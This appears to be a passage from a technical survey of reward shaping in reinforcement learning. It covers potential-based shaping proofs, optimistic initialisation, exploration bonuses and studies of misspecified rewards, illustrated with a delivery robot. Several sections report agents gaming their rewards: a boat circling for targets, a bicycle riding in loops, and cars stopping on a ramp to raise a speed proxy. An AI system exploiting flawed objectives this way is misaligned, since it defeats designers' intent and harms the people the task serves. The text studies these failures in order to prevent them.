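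That bound doesn't help when there are too many states. The bit-flipping agents described earlier also received −1 on every step, yet failed on long strings. A step penalty did remove the exploration problem in MountainCar, but the agent there has far less to search.

Sowerby and colleagues compared a step cost with a goal reward on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, and the agent learned the right policy faster with the step cost. They connect this with the *action gap*, the difference in return between the best action and the next best. The smallest gap was 0.0485 with the step cost and 0.0024 with the goal reward.

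The step cost of −20 speeds up learning because it puts the true returns below the starting estimates, which makes untried actions attractive. The gap between the rewards isn't the cause. A goal reward of 20 would create the same gap, but multiplying every reward by 20 doesn't change the choices of an ε-greedy Q-learning agent whose estimates start at 0, so the agent would learn as slowly as before.

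The two rewards are not interchangeable when the robot can get trapped. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) studies robots near staircases and steep slopes, where reaching the goal matters more than speed. Only a step cost without discounting guarantees that the plan with the highest return reaches the goal whenever possible.

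Suppose a crashed delivery robot stays where it is and goes on paying 1 per step forever. Without discounting, any risk of a crash has an infinite expected cost, so the safe route is best. At γ = 0.95 the endless cost adds up to only 20. The safe route returns −8.0 and the short route −6.8, so the robot should accept the 10% risk. The goal reward with the same discount factor also favours the short route, by 0.66 to 0.60. (In the original yard a crash ends the episode, and a step cost alone would make the drop the quickest way to stop paying.)

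### When optimism spoils a good hint

An agent with high starting estimates tries everything, which is sensible if it knows nothing about the task but wasteful if it has a reliable hint. Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this on a 25-by-25 grid using the ideal potential, which is the best return available from each state. With this potential, the right action in every state earned 0 and every wrong action earned less.

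With all starting estimates at 1, the agent failed to learn the task in 100,000 steps, because even the right action turned out worse than estimated and the agent went on to try the others. It also failed with starting estimates of −1, because many wrong actions turned out better than estimated and the agent repeated whichever it had tried. With starting estimates of 0, the agent learned quickly, but the estimates took much longer to settle. The best starting estimate was slightly pessimistic. The paper prints it as 0.01, but its reasoning requires a value just below 0. Zou and colleagues call this potential optimal for learning efficiency, but that claim is too strong if the starting estimates can prevent the agent from using it.

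A hint is useful at first only if good moves turn out better than expected and bad moves turn out worse. If every estimate starts at Q₀, a good move has to satisfy

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) > (1 − γ)Q₀,

and a bad move has to fall below that threshold. In the delivery robot's undiscounted corridor the threshold is 0. A step forward that raises the potential by 1 earns 0.9 and passes. If each step forward raised the potential by only 0.05, it would earn −0.05, and the robot would turn to other actions even though the hint pointed the right way.

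Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential of every non-terminal state by the same constant. Lowering it by b/(1 − γ) adds b to the reward on every step that doesn't end the episode. The designer sets b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting value estimate and r is the ordinary reward per step, so that the shift cancels the effect of both. The shift doesn't change how the potential ranks the non-terminal states.

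A test of this used a grid where the potential was based on the true distance to the goal, with γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1. With a reward only at the goal, the agent learned the best policy within 250,000 steps when b had the recommended value, but not with any other value tested. The recommended shifts were as small as 0.05 per step.

With a reward of −1 per step, the results were much less reliable. Some runs with the recommended shift learned very quickly, and others never learned within the limit. To add 1 to every step, the designer has to lower the potential by 20, but the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends. Any ending, including a timeout, therefore brings a large positive shaping reward, and some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

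The delivery robot's potential has a milder version of this fault. The potential is −10 at the start and 0 after a crash, so going over the drop earns a shaping reward of 10, which cancels the crash penalty. The total is −0.1, the same as for standing still for one step. Every policy's return rises by 10, so delivering is still best, but a robot that has never delivered now has little reason to avoid the drop.

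The shift also affected learning in agents that use neural networks. In Cart Pole, where an agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, agents with a shift of 0 or below learned faster than agents without shaping, while those with positive shifts had almost no success. In Mountain Car, where an agent receives a reward of -1 per step, agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 worked better. These results are averages over ten training runs per setting.

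### What a hint provably saves

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) study how much a hint can reduce the experience needed by an agent that already explores systematically. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action, builds a model of the task from those counts, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus raises the estimated value of those actions, so without a hint the algorithm may have to visit every state.

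The hint is a rough guess Ṽ(s) at the best return from each state. The algorithm uses the guess to scale the exploration bonus, so that the bonus is smaller in states where the guess is low, and to cap the estimated return of each state at βṼ(s), where β ≥ 1 is the factor by which the guess might be too low. It doesn't add the guess to the reward.

Suppose the best return from a junction is 0.8 and the hint for a side corridor is 0.4. If β is 1.5, the corridor can be worth at most 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the agent can stop exploring it after trying the entrance enough times, without searching the far end. If β is 2.5, the limit is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0, which is above 0.8, so the agent can't use the hint to rule out the corridor.

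The theorem limits the agent's *regret*, the total return it loses while learning compared with the best policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main part of the limit is

H × βṼ_max × √(S × A × T),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, Ṽ_max is the largest value in the hint, A is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. S counts only the states that the hint can't rule out. A second part covers the cost of ruling out the others and grows only with the logarithm of T. In the standard bound that Gupta and colleagues use for comparison, S includes every state and H² replaces H × βṼ_max.

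By this formula, a hint that rules out half the states halves the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret. If βṼ_max is also half of H, the number falls by another factor of four.

The proof assumes a finite number of states, rewards between 0 and 1 that the agent knows in advance, and a cap that is never below the true best return. It also assumes that the agent can't reach the same state at two different times in an episode, which a designer can arrange by including the time in the state. The result compares upper limits on regret, so it doesn't prove that every good hint helps by this much. It also doesn't apply directly to the common practice of adding a shaping reward to a different algorithm.

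In a simulated double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and the goal was at one end, these hints let the agent ignore the other half and learn much faster. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was only one way to explore. Capping the estimates generally helped more than scaling the bonus, and a very large β hurt performance. Gupta and colleagues made their hints by distorting the true best returns, so the simulations don't test misleading hints.

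### Rewards designed for speed

To find rewards that speed up learning, Sowerby and colleagues generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a lava square, where moves sometimes slip sideways. Only 5,000 of them made the intended policy best, and Q-learning learned that policy much faster with some of these than with others.

One useful predictor of learning speed was the *subjective discount*, the smallest discount factor at which the intended policy is still best. When it is low, even a short-sighted agent would choose correctly, which is close to Laud and DeJong's idea of a short reward horizon. The predictor was imperfect, because when the researchers computed rewards for a range of subjective discounts, agents learned fastest with an intermediate value rather than the lowest.

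The optimised reward for the grid was −0.0223 per step, 0.6119 at the goal and −1 for lava, instead of the usual −0.04, 1 and −1. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferred action matched the intended policy 88,364 times with the optimised reward and 83,666 times with the usual one. The improvement was under 6%, so the usual reward was already good.

One experiment used a 60-state chain with a subgoal every three states. One reward gave −0.7 at each subgoal, −1 at other states and 1 at the goal. The agent learned more slowly with this reward than with no subgoals. It learned much faster when the subgoal rewards increased towards the goal. Giving every state its own reward also helped if the rewards were well chosen, but another dense reward with an action gap close to 0 did much worse.

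This method needs the right policy and a model of the task before training begins, so it is mainly useful for showing which features of a reward speed up learning. *Tiered Reward* (2022) proposes a class of rewards that designers don't have to recalculate for each environment, and reports that agents learn quickly with them.

People can often name subgoals even when they can't say how valuable each state is. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) turned subgoals named by volunteers into potentials. Giving a high potential only to the subgoal states worked poorly. If a gate halfway along the robot's corridor has a potential of 1 and every other square has 0, the robot gains 1 on reaching the gate and loses 1 on leaving it, even when it leaves in the right direction.

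Okudo and Yamada raised the potential each time the agent reached a new subgoal and kept it raised as the agent moved on. In their tests on moving between rooms, steering a ball and picking up objects, agents learned more efficiently with this method than with the alternatives, including random subgoals.

### A small gain on a running robot

Most of the large speed-ups come from small tasks with sparse rewards. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested shaping on a simulated humanoid that had to run and turn on command (*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*). They trained it with a basic reward, then added terms for an upright body, a set height and well-aligned legs. In one version, these terms rewarded the robot directly for its posture, while in the other they served as potentials, so the robot earned reward for improving its posture.

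Over ten runs of each version, the potential-based one learned only slightly faster and reached a slightly higher basic reward. Its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct terms and 2.025 for the basic reward alone. Multiplying the shaping weights by factors from 0.1 to 10 also affected it far less. With larger weights on the direct terms, the robot ran less well in order to hold the rewarded posture.

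It isn't surprising that shaping sped up learning only a little. The basic reward was already dense, scoring the robot's speed and turning on every step, so there was no long search for a first reward that shaping could shorten.

Jeon and colleagues also found that discounting the potential made learning unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), while the learning algorithm kept its discount factor of 0.99. With this change, shaping is no longer guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. With the discount included, a robot holding a perfect posture with a potential of 1 would lose 0.01 on every step. A negative potential has the opposite effect. At γ = 0.99, the delivery robot would earn 0.1 per step for standing still at the start, which exactly cancels its step penalty.

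The simulated-arm experiments from 2025 and 2026 described earlier also show that extra reward doesn't always speed up learning. Selder and colleagues' button-pressing arm learned more slowly with larger success bonuses, and Freitag and colleagues got better results by adding the reward for smooth movement only after their agents had learned the task.

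## When does added guidance leave the best behaviour unchanged?

A designer can add guidance without changing the best policy by adding reward when the agent reaches a more promising state and subtracting the same amount when it leaves. Without the subtraction, the agent may collect more reward by going round in a loop than by doing the task. On the delivery robot's safe route with k = 0.1, suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for every step forward and no extra penalty for a step back.

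| Policy | Delivery | Step penalties | Bonuses | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 10 | −1 | 5 | 14 |
| Step back and forth until time runs out | 0 | −10 | 25 | 15 |
| Step back and forth for 90 steps, then deliver | 10 | −10 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

A robot that keeps looping and never delivers collects more reward than one that walks straight to the goal, because each loop adds 0.3 after step penalties. The best policy is therefore to keep looping and deliver on the last possible step.

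### The bicycle and the boat

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

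OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes another agent that went in circles. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game doesn't directly reward progress towards the finish. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

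DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. That description fits the bicycle better than the boat. Randløv and Alstrøm had a goal and added a bad hint about how to reach it, whereas OpenAI used the game's score as a stand-in for winning the race, so the targets had no correct reward to distort. A better form of shaping could have fixed the bicycle's reward, but the boat would also have needed a reward for finishing.

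### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* how to avoid such loops. The designer adds the potential-based shaping reward from the previous section,

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The potential of each state can be any number. The theorem is that every policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and the other way round.

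The simplest proof adds up the shaping reward along a path. Without discounting, an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃ receives

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Discounting doesn't prevent this. The move into s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and the move out of s₁ subtracts Φ(s₁) one step later, when the agent's return counts it as γΦ(s₁). After n steps the total is

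γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The same is true of an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, because γⁿ shrinks towards 0. The agent can't influence its starting state's potential, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount. This preserves the ranking of policies and the gaps between them, so a policy within 0.5 of the best return stays within 0.5 of it.

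The 1999 proof reaches the same result one action at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the best return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the average is over the states that might follow. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides and write Q′ for Q − Φ. The equation becomes

Q′(s, a) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)],

which is the same equation for the task with shaping. Q′ is therefore the best return in the shaped task. Within one state, Q and Q′ differ by the same number for every action, so the same action comes out on top.

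Setting Φ to −0.5 times the number of steps left fixes the robot's bonus. Φ is then −5 at the start and 0 at the goal. A step forward still earns 0.5, but a step back now loses 0.5.

| Policy | Task return | With the forward bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Step back and forth for 90 steps, then deliver | 0 | 27.5 | 5 |
| Step back and forth until time runs out | −10 | 15 | −5 |

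The potential adds exactly 5 to every return. A loop earns no shaping reward and still incurs 0.2 in step penalties, so the robot gains nothing by making one.

If a designer adds two shaping terms of this kind with weights w₁ and w₂, their sum is also of this kind, with the potential w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂. The designer can therefore combine as many hints as they like, with any fixed weights, without changing the best policy. Changing the weights of task terms, however, can change the best policy, as when a higher step penalty sent the robot down the dangerous route.

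### Is this the only safe form?

A designer who knows nothing else about the task needs the potential form to guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Any shaping reward of another form changes the best policy in at least one possible task.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain this using loops, assuming no discounting. If the shaping rewards around a loop add up to more than zero, the agent will prefer looping in any task where the penalty for the loop is smaller than that total and no other behaviour is better. If they add up to less than zero, the shaping can discourage the agent from a loop that the task rewards. The total around every loop therefore has to be zero.

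Two routes between the same pair of states also need equal shaping totals, or the shaping could reverse a close choice between them. If the totals don't depend on the route, they define a potential. The designer can pick any starting state, give it a potential of 0, and give every other state the total shaping reward collected on the way there from the starting state. Height works similarly, since a walker who returns to her starting point has climbed exactly as far as she has descended.

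Other bonuses can also leave the best behaviour unchanged. Suppose the robot earns 0.1 for each step forward and the step penalty k is also 0.1. The robot gains 0.1 from a loop but loses 0.2 in step penalties, so walking straight to the goal is still best. But if the designer later lowers k to 0.04, the penalties for a loop total only 0.08, and the robot will put off its delivery again.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task, a larger set than potential-based shaping allows. Doubling the task reward, for example, preserves the best policies but doesn't have the potential form. But this larger set is harder to use because it depends on the task, so a designer may need to know which actions are best before adding a hint about them.

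### What happens when an episode ends

The cancellation leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ), the discounted potential of the final state. If that potential isn't zero, the agent can earn shaping reward by choosing where to stop.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent can move to either from a state with a potential of 0. With shaping, the first ending's reward becomes 1,000γ and the second's becomes 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

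An earlier remedy was to give no shaping reward on the last step. Grześ points out that this doesn't work, because the states just before the two endings could differ in potential by the same amount as the endings. The potential has to be zero wherever an episode stops, so that the last shaping reward cancels the potential the agent has built up. A state needs zero potential only in episodes that end there, and it can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

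Designers easily overlook time limits here, which can make any state final. Suppose the robot's potential rises by 3 with each square, from 0 at the start to 27 on the last square before the goal, and the designer sets it to 0 at the goal but forgets the time limit. A robot that delivers gains 27 and loses it on the final step, so its return is still 9. A robot that stops one square short and waits loses 10 in step penalties but keeps the 27, so its return is 17. If the potential is also 0 when time runs out, the return from waiting is −10.

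If the time limit exists only for training and the algorithm bootstraps, the designer should instead leave the last state's potential unchanged, because the value estimate that the algorithm adds already reflects it.

The shaping term must also use the same discount factor as the agent's return. The humanoid experiments described earlier lost the guarantee because the two differed. If the return uses γ = 0.99 but the shaping term is the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s), a step forward earns 0.5 and the step back loses 0.495 after discounting, so each loop gains 0.005. The step penalty in the yard easily outweighs this, but in a task with no step penalty the agent would gain reward by looping.

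### Potentials that depend on time or action

A potential can change while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the potential that state had when the agent arrived. Suppose a state has a potential of 3 when the agent enters it, and the designer's program then raises it to 5. The agent gained 3 on entering, so the program must subtract 3 when the agent leaves. If it subtracts 5, the amounts no longer cancel.

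Potentials can also depend on the action, which allows hints such as "turn left here". The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. But the agent's estimates of action values then differ from the true values by an amount that varies between actions, so it can't simply choose the action with the highest estimate.

At the start of the safe route, with k = 0.1, the best return is 9 for walking forward and 8.9 for standing still for one step. If the hint gives walking forward a potential of 1 and standing still a potential of 0, the shaped estimates become 8 and 8.9. An agent that picks the higher estimate will stand still, which is the opposite of what the designer meant. It has to add the potentials back before choosing, which restores 9 and 8.9.

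### A flaw in a method for arbitrary advice

It's often easier to say which actions deserve a reward than to invent a potential for every state. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that accepts any reward as advice and converts it into a potential. The method, dynamic potential-based advice, trains a second set of estimates alongside the agent's own, so that

Φ(s, a) ≈ −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′).

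The method then gives the agent the usual difference of potentials as a reward. Rearranging the formula shows that, once the estimates have settled, this difference equals the designer's original bonus. That bonus can change the best policy, so the method could preserve it only if the agent corrected for the potential when choosing its actions.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent needed to correct only for the initial potential, so no correction was necessary if that potential was 0. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, showed that this was wrong. The agent has to add back the current potential, which moves away from 0 as soon as learning begins.

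The original experiments didn't reveal the flaw because they used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice on a grid of four squares, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an adviser gave it 1 for each move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, agents that used the original method didn't converge to the best policy, even with more exploration, but agents that added back the current potential did.

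But the correction removed the benefit. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Rewarding an action makes its potential more negative over time, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. This discourages the action the adviser rewarded.

Behboudian and colleagues then proposed *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of estimates from the task reward and another from the advice. It uses the advice to help choose actions at first, then steadily reduces the advice's influence to zero. In the small grid, the agent found the best policy despite bad advice. Good advice helped only a little there, but it clearly sped up learning in a 20-by-20 grid and in a pole-balancing task.

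These tests somewhat favoured PIES because the researchers chose how fast the advice faded according to how good it was. In the small grid, the bad adviser's advice faded over 5 episodes and the good adviser's over 50. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice can't choose the rate this way. The guarantee also applies only if enough training remains after the advice has gone.

### Exploration bonuses in a long game

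Many current agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. This bonus depends on everything the agent has seen, so an ordinary potential can't express it. The bonus can also distract the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, agents that learn with one popular bonus tend to seek out danger, which researchers call "dancing with skulls".

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this game to test several methods that are supposed to keep the best policy unchanged. It compared them with an agent that simply received the exploration bonus, random network distillation, on top of the game's reward.

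One of the methods, potential-based intrinsic motivation, adds the bonuses during the episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Discounting would shrink this final penalty as valued from the start of the episode, so the method divides it by γ once for each earlier step. Episodes in the team's earlier, successful tests lasted at most 640 steps, which multiplies the penalty by up to about 600 at γ = 0.99. Episodes of Montezuma's Revenge can last 4,500 steps, which multiplies it by more than 10¹⁹. The guarantee still held, but with a penalty this large the agents almost immediately learned to stand still and never earned any reward from the game.

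A related method, generalised reward matching, can instead subtract each bonus after a short delay. A one-step delay worked best in preliminary tests, but agents still scored significantly worse than with the plain bonus. Agents trained with PIES scored well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered. Forbes and colleagues tried only one fading schedule in this game, so a slower one might do better.

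Their own method, ADOPS, starts from the observation that a bonus doesn't have to cancel out. It may depend on the agent's actions as long as the best actions remain best and the others remain worse. The agent keeps separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and the method intervenes in only two cases:

- If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward, but the bonus would make it look at least as good overall, the method lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse.
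- If an action is at least as good on task reward, but the bonus would make it look worse overall, the method raises the bonus until the action looks equally good.

Suppose the delivery robot expects 9 in task reward and 2 in future bonuses from its current policy, or 11 in total. Stepping into an unfamiliar square and back would reduce its task return to 8.8, but it would earn a bonus of 1.5 and still leave 2 in later bonuses, for a total of 12.3. ADOPS cuts the 1.5 bonus to just under 0.2, so the detour is worth just under 11. The method doesn't lower the bonus at all if the robot has never delivered anything and expects the same task reward from every action, which is when it most needs to explore.

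In Montezuma's Revenge, all three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than the plain bonus over 20 runs each, and all three beat PIES by a wide margin. Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant advantage over the plain bonus for only one version, ADOPES (p = 0.038), which phases in the corrections as the agent's estimates improve. Another version, which halved the exploration bonus, learned faster than the rest, so PIES may have started well simply because its bonus was shrinking towards a better weight.

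The evidence for the method is promising but limited, since it comes from a single game and the p-value for the key comparison isn't far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The proof also assumes accurate estimates of future reward and an algorithm that won't settle on a policy if changing one action would clearly improve it. A higher score doesn't prove that the best policy stayed the same, because none of these agents is known to have reached it.

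### Learning speed, safety and unfinished training

The 1999 theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. It guarantees that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't cover how long an agent takes to find that policy. A good potential speeds up learning and a bad one can slow it down, as described in the previous section.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the robot will be safe while it learns. Suppose the designer sets the potential to minus the number of steps to the goal along the shortest path, so it is −6 at the start, and the safe route begins with a step away from the goal. The robot loses shaping reward on that step, while on the short route it gains shaping reward from the first step. With k = 0.1 and c = 10, the safe route returns 15 with shaping and the short one returns 13.4. The safe route is still better by 1.6, the same margin as without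 shaping. But the robot will probably learn the short route first, and it will crash on one run in ten until it tries something else.

If exploration fades before the robot has walked the safe route often enough, it will finish training on the short one, even though an unshaped robot might have found the better policy. Most agents with neural networks end up with a policy that falls short of the best, and shaping can affect which one. The theorem guarantees that any given policy falls short by the same amount with or without shaping, but not that the agent will learn the same policy in both cases.

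Potential-based shaping also preserves every fault in the original reward. In the NetHack experiment, the task gave a reward of 50 for standing next to anything that looked like the oracle. A potential-based hint would have left hallucination just as rewarding.

### Several objectives and several agents

Some designers keep their objectives separate instead of adding them up. A policy is then *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. If the objectives are deliveries and speed, the robot's two routes are both Pareto optimal, because the safe route delivers every parcel in 10 steps and the short route delivers 90% in 6 steps.

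*Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Mannion, Duggan and Howley, 2017) reports that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Pareto-optimal policies unchanged, citing a proof in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues. The earlier cancellation suggests why, since shaping shifts all policies by the same amount on a given objective and so doesn't change their ranking on that objective.

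With several agents, the guarantee is that shaping preserves the set of *Nash equilibria*, which are combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. The rule about endings also matters here, as a game discussed by Grześ shows. Two agents earn 10 if they coordinate, lose 10 if they fail to, and earn 9 if the first agent chooses a safe option at the start. Failing to coordinate is never an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better with the safe option. But if the failure ending kept a potential of 30 while the others had 0, failing would be worth 20 and would become an equilibrium.

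Mannion and colleagues tested shaping in a simulation where 50 agents each chose one of five sections of a beach for the day. One objective was to avoid sections that were too crowded or too empty, and the other was to mix two types of agent evenly. The researchers had worked out all 12 Pareto-optimal outcomes in advance. They added the two objectives with equal weight and applied the shaping to the total.

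| Reward | Pareto-optimal outcomes found in 50 runs, out of 12 | Average coverage, 50 agents (best possible 1.98) | Average coverage, 100 agents (best possible 3.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward only | 0 | 1.43 | 2.16 |
| With a weak potential | 1 | 1.46 | 1.97 |
| With a good potential | 10 | 1.83 | 2.85 |

Coverage measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs the agents' solutions achieve. The good potential drew all the agents to the middle section, which works because the best outcomes overcrowd one section and keep the others pleasant. The weak potential spread the agents evenly. With 100 agents, it led to worse results than using no potential, although the theorem applies to both potentials. None of the three rewards in the table led the larger group to any of its 19 Pareto-optimal outcomes.

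A reward that gave each agent the difference between the group's score and the score the group would have had without that agent did better than all of these. Agents with this reward found all 12 outcomes on the smaller beach and 16 of the 19 on the larger one. But calculating it requires the exact formula for the group's score and full knowledge of what every agent is doing, whereas the good potential needed only a rough idea of where a crowd would do least harm.

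## Does a more capable agent make a slightly wrong reward more harmful?

A flaw in a reward does no damage until the agent is good enough to exploit it. In the NetHack experiment, agents that learned only from the oracle reward never discovered the hallucination trick because they couldn't survive long enough to try it. A reward that works for a weak agent may therefore fail for a stronger one. But greater skill can also make a flaw harmless, as with the delivery robot.

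Suppose each step of delay does 0.4 units of harm, but the designer sets the step penalty k to 0.6. The crash penalty c is 10, as before. The chance of a crash on the short route, q, has been 10% so far, but now suppose it falls as the robot becomes more skilled. The short route returns 10 − 20q − 6k and the safe route returns 10 − 10k. At k = 0.6, the robot switches to the short route once q is below 12%. At the correct value of 0.4, it would switch only once q is below 8%.

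| Crash rate on the short route | Route the robot learns at k = 0.6 | Return in training | Intended return (k = 0.4) | Best possible intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Safe | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 11% | Short | 4.2 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| 10% | Short | 4.4 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| 5% | Short | 5.4 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The wrong weight does harm only when the crash rate, q, is between 8% and 12%. A robot that crashes more often takes the safe route under either penalty, and one that crashes less often takes the short route under either. As q falls past 12%, the robot switches to the short route and the intended return drops abruptly from 6.0 to 5.2. Both routes return 4.0 in training at that point, so a designer watching the training score sees nothing unusual.

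That drop of 0.8 is the error in the weight (0.2) multiplied by the four steps saved. More generally, if one weight is off by δ, the best policy for the wrong reward earns less true reward than the truly best policy by at most δ times the difference between their totals for that term. More skill can raise this limit if it lets the agent change that term's total by more.

Greater skill doesn't fix a faulty measure in the same way. Once the robot from the earlier example can grip the cord and pull the delivery tag towards itself, it can cheat in three steps, while an honest delivery takes at least six no matter how well it drives.

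### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, carried out an early systematic test. They trained agents on a deliberately flawed *proxy reward* and scored them on a *true reward* that the agents never received. They used four simulations:

- Autonomous cars drive among simulated human drivers.
- A policymaker tightens or relaxes social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, in a population based on Austin, Texas.
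- A controller gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- A plane flies over a river in the Atari game Riverraid.

The proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some gave the right terms the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for acceleration, which stood in for carbon emissions. Others used the wrong measure, such as average speed instead of commute time. One had the wrong scope, because it measured speed only near the point where cars join the highway.

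The researchers varied capability mainly by scaling the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. The table shows whether the true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether it fell suddenly.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
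| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed instead of commute time | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Health penalty too small | Weight | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Measure | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | Measure | No | No |
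| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost | Measure | Yes | No |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell sharply at a critical network size. Pan and colleagues call these sudden changes *phase transitions* because the agent's behaviour becomes qualitatively different.

The clearest example is the proxy that rewards average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the autonomous cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the autonomous cars on the ramp. Suppose ten cars are driving at 30 metres per second, and if an eleventh merged, all eleven would drive at 25. If the eleventh car stops on the ramp instead, the average speed is 300/11, or about 27. Stopping earns a higher proxy reward even though the people in the stopped car never reach their destination.

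In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier. It kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did better on everything the proxy measured. But strict rules when few people are visibly ill may provoke public anger, and the proxy left out that political effect.

The insulin case is less clearly a failure. Larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. Pan and colleagues count this as misaligned because their true reward is the total cost to a patient with little money. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses health as the true reward and cost as the flawed proxy. Its agent sacrifices the patient's health to save money.

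A wrong measure can also be harmless. The Riverraid agents with a shooting penalty earned reward for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. (Some agents did find a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without flying.)

Three smaller tests varied capability in other ways. When agents trained longer on the Riverraid proxy that underweighted smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell. Finer control over a car's acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the policymaker better information, had a similar but weaker effect.

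Only one of the four wrong weights did harm as the networks grew, compared with four of the five wrong measures or scopes. This fits the limit on damage from a wrong weight, but researchers built all nine proxies to be flawed, so these counts can't show how common such failures are. The counts also depend on the test, since the Riverraid weight looked harmless when researchers varied network size but not when they varied training length. For a separate dataset, one researcher compared the policies' true rewards and labelled most of the policies from each misweighted traffic reward as problematic (7 of 10 and 9 of 12).

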